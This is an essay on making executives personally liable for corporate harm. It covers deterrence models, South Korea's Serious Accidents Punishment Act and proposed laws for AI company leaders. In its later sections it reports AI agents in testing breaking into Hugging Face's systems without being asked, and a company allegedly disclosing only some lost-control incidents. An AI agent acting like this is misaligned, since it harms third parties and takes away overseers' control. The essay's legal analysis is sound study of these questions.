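If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to pay for. It can pass that incentive on to its staff through pay, promotion and dismissal. In theory, the state then doesn't need to punish individuals.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why this can fail. A company can take only so much from an employee, who can find another job and may not own much. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and reduces the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

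The company cannot see whether the employee takes care, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold the year's wage. To attract a careful employee, it must offer $32,323, which is worth $30,000 on average after accounting for the cost of care and the risk of losing the wage. But an employee who accepts that wage and takes no care can expect $31,030, so the employee is careless even though the company pays for the full harm.

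Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk of a fine. A careful employee still expects $30,000, but a careless one expects only $28,000, so the employee takes care. The company's expected cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state deducts the employee's fine from what the company owes.

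If even a fine that takes everything a person has is too small to deter them, the state can add the threat of prison. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental harm, call it a possible "second best alternative", because prisons are expensive and stop people from working. Polinsky and Shavell would punish only negligent employees, while making the company pay regardless of fault. People take care and almost nobody goes to prison if courts judge care accurately, but if courts make mistakes, careful people may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

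The employee in this model directly controls the risk, which describes the vice-president in the example case quite well but the chief executive less well. A chief executive can reduce the risk only by getting other people to take care. Park and Hahn (2024) treat this as a separate problem in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* They show that harsher liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the effect depends partly on how much control managers have over workers.

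### When violations are hard to detect

A company also has less reason to take care if it will probably get away with a violation. Economists usually propose raising the fine to compensate, so if the authorities detect one violation in ten, the fine should be ten times the harm. This works until the fine exceeds what the company can pay.

Suppose fixing the danger in the engineer's report would cost $20 million, and the authorities would have a 10% chance of finding out if the company did nothing. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the violation unprofitable, but the company is worth only $100 million. The vice-president would get a $500,000 bonus for meeting the budget, has $3 million in savings, and would consider a year in prison as bad as losing $4 million.

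| Threat | Chance of paying it | Expected cost | Gain from the violation | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loses everything ($100 million) | 10% | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Vice-president loses all savings ($3 million) | 10% | $300,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Vice-president loses all savings and spends a year in prison (equivalent to $7 million) | 10% | $700,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
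| The same, but prosecutors can prove the vice-president's guilt in only a fifth of the violations they find | 2% | $140,000 | $500,000 | No |

A legislature could deter the vice-president in the last row by raising the sentence to more than five and a half years, or by making guilt easier to prove, so that prosecutors succeed in at least 72% of the cases they find instead of 20%. These numbers are invented, and real people do not calculate so precisely. But criminologists who study ordinary crime have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. If the same is true of executives, requiring companies to record who received a warning could improve safety more than a longer maximum sentence would.

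### Why a company might stop looking

Jennifer Arlen pointed out in the 1990s that harsher penalties on a company can backfire by making it less willing to conduct internal audits. These audits discourage offences, but they also produce evidence that the authorities can use against the company.

For example, suppose staff commit ten offences a year, the authorities detect one of them, and the fine is $10 million. An audit programme would prevent four of the ten, but the authorities could use its records to detect half of the other six. The company's yearly fines would rise from $10 million to $30 million, so it is better off not looking. Doubling the fine makes this worse, because auditing would then add $40 million to the company's fines instead of $20 million. A large discount for self-reporting solves the problem. If the fine drops by 90% for offences the company finds and reports, the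 company pays $3 million a year with the audits, compared with $10 million without them.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines how the law should structure a company's liability and how to divide liability between the company and its staff. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring within professional firms.

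Executives who are personally liable for whatever an audit uncovers have an incentive to avoid audits. A due diligence duty can reverse that incentive by making them liable for failing to audit.

### What researchers have measured

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence. It grouped the methods into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single methods, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied between types of study. Combinations looked more promising. The reviewers compared them to the "responsive regulation" that Braithwaite recommends, which uses an enforcement pyramid like the one in his book with Fisse.

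This casts doubt on whether punishment alone works, but it is weak evidence against jailing executives, because none of the four categories isolates personal punishment and an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. 3ie, an organisation that assesses evidence for policymakers, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the review but notes that most of its tests had limits.

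The best evidence that personal liability changes how executives behave comes from nineteenth-century New England. Bankers there could lose their own wealth if their bank failed, including property their wives had brought to the marriage. States then passed laws protecting wives' property, which limited the liability of bankers who married afterwards. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this change to compare banks between 1867 and 1880.

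Banks whose managers had married after the change, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital. They were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, so other differences between bankers who married earlier and later, such as age, are less likely to explain the results.

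These bankers worked without deposit insurance or the expectation of a government rescue, so their customers had more reason to watch them than customers do today. They also lost money automatically when the bank did, without anyone having to prove what they had known. The study therefore supports measures such as deferring bonuses and cancelling them after a failure more directly than it supports criminal trials.

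There appears to be no study of similar quality on Britain's senior managers regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority published its own evaluation in December 2020, and nearly all the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Researchers could in principle compare banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with insurers, which joined in 2018, and most other financial firms, which joined in 2019. This would be difficult because misconduct often takes years to come to light and the pandemic began a few months after the last group joined.

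### South Korea's law for chief executives

South Korea provides a better test because its Serious Accidents Punishment Act targets the heads of companies and took effect in two stages. The Act has applied to businesses with at least 50 employees since 27 January 2022 and to those with five to 49 since January 2024. Businesses with fewer than five are exempt from its workplace rules.

The duties fall on the person who represents the business and has overall authority over it, or on someone with corresponding responsibility for safety. According to KLRI's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), an English translation, this person must:

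- set up and run a safety management system with the necessary staff and budget;
- make and carry out plans to stop accidents from recurring;
- comply with the authorities' orders to correct problems;
- take the management measures needed to comply with other safety laws.

If a breach of these duties leads to a worker's death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won, unless it supervised with due care. Similar duties protect the public from defective products, public facilities and vehicles.

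As with Australia's due diligence duty, the chief executive need not have known of the particular danger, but prosecutors must connect the breach to the harm.

Courts have imprisoned few of the many people they have convicted. Jang Se-hee's *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (2026), a news report based on court data, counts 228 defendants, including companies, who had received first-instance verdicts by June 2026. Judges sentenced 107 of them to prison but suspended 98 of the sentences, so nine people faced immediate prison. They fined another 75 and acquitted 16. Eleven of the 16 district courts that heard these cases suspended every prison term they imposed.

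Of 85 executives whose sentences had become final by June 2026, three went to prison and 77 received suspended terms. The average fine for their companies was 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum.

The head of Hankook Steel was the first company head to go to prison under the Act, after a 1.2-ton heat shield crushed a worker in his sixties. An appeal court upheld the one-year term, according to Asia Economy's *The CEO of Hankook Steel, First to Receive Prison Sentence*. The former chief executive of Samkang S&C got two years, and Asia Economy reported that the company was fined 2 billion won. But repeated deaths do not always lead to prison. Five workers have died at SeAH Besteel's Gunsan plant since the Act took effect. In November 2026 a court gave the company's former chief executive a two-year suspended sentence, according to Kim Dong-wook's *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’* (2026).

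Owners who sit above the chief executive are harder to convict. In February 2026 a court declined to hold one such owner responsible, and a union federation quoted by Asia Economy said the ruling had "neutralized" the Act. A lawyer told Asia Economy that the Act was meant to apply to bosses in Seoul who neglected safety investment while only plant managers were punished. In the lawyer's view, prosecutors cannot punish an owner without a concrete link between the owner's decisions and the accident.

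### The Aricell fire

The longest sentence under the Act came after a fire on 24 June 2024 at a lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. Batteries exploded on the second floor of a building owned by Aricell, and 23 workers died, 18 of them foreigners. Most of the victims were in a work area separated from its exit by partitions and a temporary wall. Some survivors hurt themselves jumping from windows.

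In September 2025 a district court sentenced Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, Park Joong-un, a senior executive, to 15 years in prison each. The Star's *Jail time cut for CEO in battery plant fire* (2026) reports that the court said the company had put profit ahead of workers' safety. In April 2026 an appeal court reduced the terms to four years for the father and seven for the son.

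The appeal court overturned some of the charges, including those over emergency exits. It read the rules as requiring an exit for each building, not each floor, so an exit on the first floor was enough. It also found no clear legal standard for emergency passageways, and it considered that bereaved families had accepted compensation. According to The Korea Times (2026), the judges also saw insufficient grounds to conclude that the father had intended to evade liability under the Act.

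The Supreme Court upheld both sentences and Aricell's fine of 800 million won on 20 October 2026, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026). The court agreed that the father, as chief executive, bore the duties set out in the Act, and that Aricell's rules for assessing risk had not properly covered the danger of lithium explosions.

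Four years is a long sentence for a chief executive compared with the other cases. The appeal also shows how much a conviction can depend on detailed technical rules. A general duty to run a safety system was enough to convict the father, but for exits and passageways the judges looked for a specific requirement and found none.

### Did deaths fall?

The labour ministry's count of deaths in accidents it investigates has fallen since the Act took effect. The figures in the table are from Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

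| January to September | Deaths | Smallest businesses the Act covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | 50 employees |
| 2023 | 459 | 50 employees |
| 2024 | 443 | 5 employees |
| 2025 | 457 | 5 employees |
| 2026 | 366 | 5 employees |

Deaths were already falling before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) lists 1,476 fatal accidents among insured workers in 2000 and 828 in 2021, an average fall of nearly 3% a year. At that rate, the January to September count would have dropped by about 8% between 2022 and 2025, and it actually dropped by 10%. The two counts use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little of the decline in those years to attribute to the Act. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government was reluctant to credit the Act when full-year deaths fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023.

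The 20% fall in 2026 is much larger than expected from the trend, but the Act was already four years old. By then, President Lee Jae Myung's new government had raided companies, spent more on preventing accidents and extended protections to subcontracted workers, according to Allwork.Space's *South Korea launches sweeping worker safety reforms to address workplaces of death* (2025). About two-thirds of the fall came from construction, which had been in a slump, so fewer people may have been at risk.

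Manufacturing deaths rose by 11% to 132, but without a factory fire in March that killed 14 people, the number would have been about the same as the year before. At manufacturing workplaces with 50 or more employees, deaths rose by 31%, according to Kim Yong-hun's *산재 사망 20% 줄었는데 제조업은 ‘역주행’* (2026). A law that worked mainly by frightening the heads of big companies should have had some of its clearest effects at these larger workplaces.

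The best evaluation so far is by Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*. They used national statistics for 2017 to 2023 and a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in businesses covered by a law with changes in those that are not. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra improvement in the covered group is probably due to the law. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide. Rates of work-related disease fell significantly in construction, but one positive result among several outcomes and industries could be chance.

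Several features of this test could hide a real effect. It covers only the first two years, when companies were still setting up safety systems and courts had decided few cases. Small businesses knew that the Act would apply to them from 2024, so some may have prepared early, making the two groups look alike. The boundary between the groups was also unclear. The Financial News' *Exception under Serious Accidents Law* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court held in January 2026 that a factory with fewer than 50 workers can be covered if the whole company has 50 or more.

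The comparison will be harder to repeat because the Act now covers nearly everyone. In 2026 deaths fell by 21% at workplaces with 50 or more employees and by 19% at smaller ones. The Act could have worked equally well on both groups, or it could have done nothing while inspections or the construction slump reduced deaths everywhere.

It is also unclear how much of a threat the Act has been in practice. More than 1,200 people died in the accidents the ministry investigated in 2022 and 2023, but by June 2026 first-instance courts had given only nine people prison sentences that were not suspended. Many of the deaths were at businesses the Act did not yet cover, and a suspended sentence is still a criminal conviction. Even so, a chief executive looking at these numbers would not think prison was likely. The Korean results therefore cannot show what would happen if executives expected to be imprisoned.

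The threat of personal punishment may soon grow. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered guidelines that would set a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident and allow up to 15 years in the worst cases, but it has not set a date for adopting them. Choi Yong-rak's *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과* (2026) reports that in October the National Assembly approved penalties of up to 5% of operating profit for companies with repeated deaths. If deaths keep falling, it will be difficult to separate the effect of penalties on executives from the effect of penalties on companies.

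### Have the feared side effects appeared?

Critics of personal liability expect it to make executives too cautious, drive good people away from senior jobs, and encourage paperwork and concealment. Researchers have measured these effects even less than the effect on safety.

The New England study offers some evidence on whether greater liability made bankers too cautious. If bankers with more to lose had refused to finance worthwhile risks, nearby businesses should have invested less in new technology. Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers had adopted steam power, which was expensive to install. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but whether those banks' presidents had married before or after the change in the law made no difference. Greater liability therefore reduced reckless lending without any visible loss of this kind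 of investment.

In South Korea, researchers have linked the Act to weaker long-term investment in environmental, social and governance (ESG) activities. They suggest it raised companies' short-term costs and uncertainty, according to Asia Economy. This is a possible drawback of the Act, but it does not show that companies gave up useful products or projects because their executives feared prison.

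Nobody appears to have measured whether the Act made chief executives harder to recruit. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased the duties of directors and executives. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang studied more than 8,000 public companies and found that afterwards premiums for directors' insurance doubled, directors' pay rose, and boards appointed more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, but fewer serving executives. Companies still filled their boards. The study cannot separate the effect of fear of liability from that of the extra work the law created, and it provides little evidence about chief executives, who earn much more than directors.

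Complaints about defensive paperwork are common. In 2022 Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described safety staff preparing files to protect their chief executive instead of improving conditions. Jung Jin-woo, a safety engineering professor, told Allwork.Space that companies pushed to meet impossible standards "may focus on just pretending to do it". A survey reported in Choi's *4 Out of 10 Companies "Don't Know the Serious Accident Punishment Act"* found that the share of companies able to respond to the Act rose from 31% to 61% in its first year. The increase could mean that more companies had working safety systems or only that more had the right documents, and nobody has measured how much of the new paperwork is useful.

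Concealment is a serious concern in South Korea because employers were hiding injuries long before the Act. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* reports that in 2014 the country recorded non-fatal injuries for only 0.53% of workers, compared with an average of 2.7% in developed countries, yet had the highest rate of work-related deaths among them. With so many deaths, the low injury rate probably reflects underreporting. *Prohibition on Changing Workplaces and Fatal Occupational Injuries among Chinese Migrant Workers* cites an estimate that over 70% of injured migrant workers did not claim compensation.

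Deaths are a better measure of safety than injuries because they are harder to hide. Park, Woo and Lee note that reported injuries and diseases rose between 2017 and 2023 while deaths fell slightly. If the Act had caused widespread concealment, reported injuries would probably have fallen relative to deaths. But this is only weak evidence against concealment, since changes in who claims compensation could also explain the rise. The figures also don't show whether warnings and near misses are being concealed, which is the main worry in aviation.

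### Rare disasters

Most deaths in the Korean statistics are from common kinds of accident. Falls, for instance, caused about a third of deaths in the first nine months of 2026. Because there are hundreds of deaths a year, researchers can detect a moderate change fairly quickly, but the worst disasters happen too rarely for them to do the same.

Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, and a new law halves that rate. The chance of no disaster in the first five years would be 78% without the law and 88% with it, so five years without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the law worked. Even if disasters stopped entirely, it would take about 60 years to reach a disaster-free period so long that it had only a 5% chance of happening under the old rate.

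Measuring common accidents instead can be misleading, because different precautions prevent different kinds of harm. The personal injury record at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. A later inquiry found that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Similarly, deaths from falls in South Korea dropped by 38% in the same nine months of 2026 as the factory fire that killed 14 people.

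## How would these rules apply to the leaders of AI companies?

The disasters that AI developers warn about would be rare and very large, so legislators will probably have to decide how to treat these companies' leaders before anyone has useful statistics. For now, no American or British law appears to make executives personally liable just because their company's AI system did harm. They could be held liable mainly under older laws, most of which require a person to have done, intended or known of something wrong. These laws are hard to apply when an AI system does harm that nobody told it to do.

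### What AI executives risk today

An AI executive, like any other executive, can go to prison for defrauding investors or obstructing a regulator. The FTC can also seek an order governing an executive's future conduct. People who personally take part in a negligent act can owe damages to whoever it hurts, even if they were acting for a company.

Laws written for AI mostly penalise the company. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers, for instance if they don't follow their own published safety framework. Under another California statute, defendants can no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

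Workplace safety law may already expose the directors of AI companies to prosecution. In Britain and Australia, a business must protect the public as well as its own staff from risks that its work creates. If an AI system physically hurt someone because its developer had been careless, prosecutors could try to charge the developer under these laws. Its directors could also be liable in Britain if the offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect, and in Australia if they had failed in their duty of due diligence. No prosecutor appears to have tried this, and these laws would probably not cover an incident that only exposed data.

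### Do the lawsuits name individuals?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little human direction.) Nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked them to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the incident on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100" as defendants, but names no individuals. The "Does" are placeholders that allow the state to add defendants later. Californian complaints routinely include them, so they are not a sign that Bonta plans to add executives.

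The suit is civil and relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. Courts can also count one violation for each person a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

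Bonta could have tried to sue executives too. California courts allow claims under the unfair-practices law against people who personally took part in the unlawful practice and controlled it. Bonta would need internal evidence to prove that, and he says OpenAI has refused to give him detailed information. His complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of trouble before the break-in. Whether the signs were ignored or missed may not matter much in a claim against the company, but it could decide a claim against an executive, because only an executive who ignored the signs would have known about them.

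OpenAI said California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Some private lawsuits name individuals. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the boy's conversations with ChatGPT, and several later suits by other families also name Altman. OpenAI denies responsibility. A mother's 2024 suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, named its two founders, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports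 that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for deceptive practices, but this is weak evidence because the articles on the site that published it appear to be machine-written.

A lawsuit can name an AI executive on an allegation alone, but no court appears to have found one personally liable for what an AI system did. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so people suing them would have to prove negligence. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts could sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference would apply to the company, but not to any individual in it.

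### A crime that nobody meant to commit

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face incident would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a crime.

This makes it harder to hold an executive liable in the usual ways. Accessorial and extended management liability both depend on an offence by the company or someone else. Here there may be no such offence, because a company is normally guilty of a serious crime only if some person had a guilty mind. That leaves direct liability for the executive's own wrongs.

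*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that to bring a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju thinks the first company to have an AI agent hack could say it had not known what its agents could do, but that no company can say so after the third or fourth hack.

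Kajunju's argument shows recklessness better than knowledge. A developer that has seen several break-ins knows another is possible, but that doesn't mean it knows an agent is entering a particular computer. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they got into the computer intentionally.

### Diamantis: treat the system like an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would solve this by treating the AI system's conduct as the company's. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises his proposal. The law assumes that a company can act only through people, which Diamantis considers obsolete. If a company controlled an AI system and benefited from what it did, the law would attribute the system's conduct to the company, much as American law already attributes employees' crimes at work to their employer. A court could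 infer the company's guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

Existing criminal laws would then apply to what AI systems do, and courts could adopt the rule without waiting for Congress. However, an agent that breaks out of a test is out of control in the ordinary sense, so the rule would cover it only if "control" meant the power to design, limit and shut down the system, rather than command over each action. It could also be hard to prove that the developer benefited, since the main results for a developer whose agent attacks another company during a test are bad publicity and a lawsuit.

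Slabe objects that the company would be guilty no matter how good its safeguards were. American companies already face this kind of liability when employees commit crimes, although prosecutors and judges take compliance programmes into account. Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern, because investigating how agents behaved is complex and expensive. A company's first serious incident might have no pattern behind it.

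Diamantis's rule would not by itself make any executive guilty. But once the company had committed an offence, a law like Britain's could make officers liable if they had consented to it, connived in it or allowed it through neglect.

### Slabe: make the company prove its precautions

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposes a new failure-to-prevent offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. It would not have to prove what anyone intended. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

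Slabe based this offence on Britain's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence, which applies only if someone has committed fraud. The AI version requires only harm, so prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's behaviour into the definition of a crime. Slabe calls it, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed, meaning the defendant would have to disprove negligence.

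Others would drop the defence. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals and argues that developers should pay for any harm, however careful they were. Slabe is sympathetic to this approach for compensation but not for criminal law. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries, and might discourage useful work.

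The main difficulty with Slabe's offence is that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions are. Axios points out that norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes it harder for people suing a developer to prove negligence. Under a reverse burden, the same uncertainty would hurt the developer. A careful company could be convicted because, unlike a Queensland mine manager, it had no accepted standard to point to. Slabe's claim that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" would be more convincing once such standards existed.

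The words "developed and deployed" could also leave a gap. A business that builds an agent on another company's model has deployed a system but may not have developed it. The company that made the model could argue that the business had removed the model's safeguards. Axios mentions this problem of dividing responsibility, which is worst for models that anyone can download and modify.

Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* to show that the idea is not foreign to American law. But those cases left the legal burden of proof with the prosecution and concerned individual officers, whereas Slabe's offence applies only to companies. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that can send officers to prison for up to 25 years, but the AI proposal has no equivalent. If a legislature added one, it would have to decide who must prove the executive's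 fault.

### What legislators have proposed

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover hacking by AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news summary, describes the main terms of their AI Agent Accountability Act. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators, who run the agents, would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage.

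"Should have known" describes negligence. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than negligence. In the example case, a chief executive who saw only the summary might have been negligent but was probably not reckless, so the final wording could decide whether prosecutors had a case.

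It is also unclear whether "developer" would include the people who run the company. According to the headline of Murphy's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, developers must prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time", and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Because a company can't be imprisoned, the Act would have to name officers or rely on the ordinary rules for accessories.

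*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would set much longer sentences for a different kind of offence. According to their official summary, the act would ban anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that matched or exceeded people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. Individuals who violated or tried to get around these prohibitions could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

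Under this bill, prosecutors could bring charges before any harm occurred. They would not have to trace a warning through layers of management, because a chief executive usually knows which systems the company is building. The dispute would more likely be about whether a system met the definition, which includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. The summary does not specify a fault element, but American courts generally presume one when the penalty is severe, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that the accused knew what the system could do.

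Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed in September 2026 to make companies criminally responsible when their chatbots take part in crimes. Nair reports that the plan would cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, and would build on Florida's law against aiding and abetting. That law normally requires the helper to have intended the crime. If the new offence kept this requirement, it would seldom apply to a developer whose chatbot gave a stranger bad advice. Without it, a company could be guilty as an accomplice to a crime that none of its staff knew about.

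An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026.

SB 3444 would make it even more important to find out who knew about the danger. Victims of a careless developer would get no compensation from the company unless they could show something worse than carelessness, such as that someone had shelved a warning. In the example case, their compensation might depend on whether a court attributed the vice-president's state of mind to the company.

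| Proposal | Who would be liable | Fault required | Who would bear the burden | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Any person or company that violates or evades the ban or pause | Not stated in the summary; probably knowledge | Prosecution, unless the text says otherwise | Announced in September; not law |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers: negligence or recklessness, as accounts differ; operators: knowledge or recklessness | Apparently the prosecution, or whoever sues | Announced around 1 October; not law |
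| Florida proposal | Companies with practical control of the system | Not settled | Not settled | Early proposal; the next regular session starts in March 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers lose protection if they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish the reports | Intent or recklessness, if they published the reports | Unclear; defendants usually have to prove an immunity | Does not appear to have become law |
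| GUARD Act | Companies whose chatbots sexually exploit minors or urge them to harm themselves | Knowledge or reckless disregard, in the 2025 version | Prosecution | Passed a Senate committee in April; not law |

Reports differ on whether Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described the bill as a plan. Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders–Casar bill, but it faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The GUARD Act, whose criminal penalties are fines, passed committee unanimously, as the Office of Senator Hawley announced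 in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

In September, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had also discussed making AI companies show that they are taking reasonable precautions. This resembles the defence in Slabe's offence, except that the company would presumably have to show its precautions before anyone was hurt. At the Senate hearing, Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for developers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death.

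### The public argument over personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements covered by American food and drug law. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that legal responsibility for these products kept him awake at night, and he considers that a good thing. In his experience, such responsibility makes leaders look for risks that are not on any checklist and ensure that they hear about problems early. He argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while risking nothing themselves.

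Tsetis wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, hide problems, ignore their safety teams' warnings, or give those teams too little money. He would not punish leaders for every failure, and he does not say whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Only the rule against underfunding could easily apply to a chief executive who honestly knew nothing. The others would cover the vice-president in the example case, whom existing kinds of law can already reach more easily than the chief executive.

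He exaggerates when he claims that AI leaders risk nothing, since lawsuits name them. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is asking for stricter rules on companies he partly owns. That makes his argument only somewhat more credible, because investors might prefer a rule that punishes executives to one that imposes huge fines on the company.

According to the summary of the economist Dean Baker's *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (Common Dreams, 2026), AI leaders are choosing to endanger other people's lives and property for profit, and "should be forced to pay a very high price" if they mess up. The comparison with drunk driving is useful because a drunk driver commits an offence before hurting anyone. But drivers can find out the alcohol limit and know roughly how much they have drunk. AI safety has no such limit yet, and in a large company the person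 making the risky decision may be several levels below the chief executive.

AI companies have mostly responded to calls for regulation rather than calls to imprison their leaders. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can be prosecuted for breaking it.

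Several Republican senators at the hearing warned against falling behind China. This is an argument against slowing AI companies down, so its strength depends on how much a given rule would slow them. A ban on advanced development would slow them a great deal, but a law against hiding known dangers from a regulator would barely slow an honest company.

A better objection is that personal liability discourages companies from looking for problems. Slabe reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. Fear of prison might have prevented such reviews. But if Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents, so goodwill alone is not enough to ensure disclosure.

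### The example case at an AI developer

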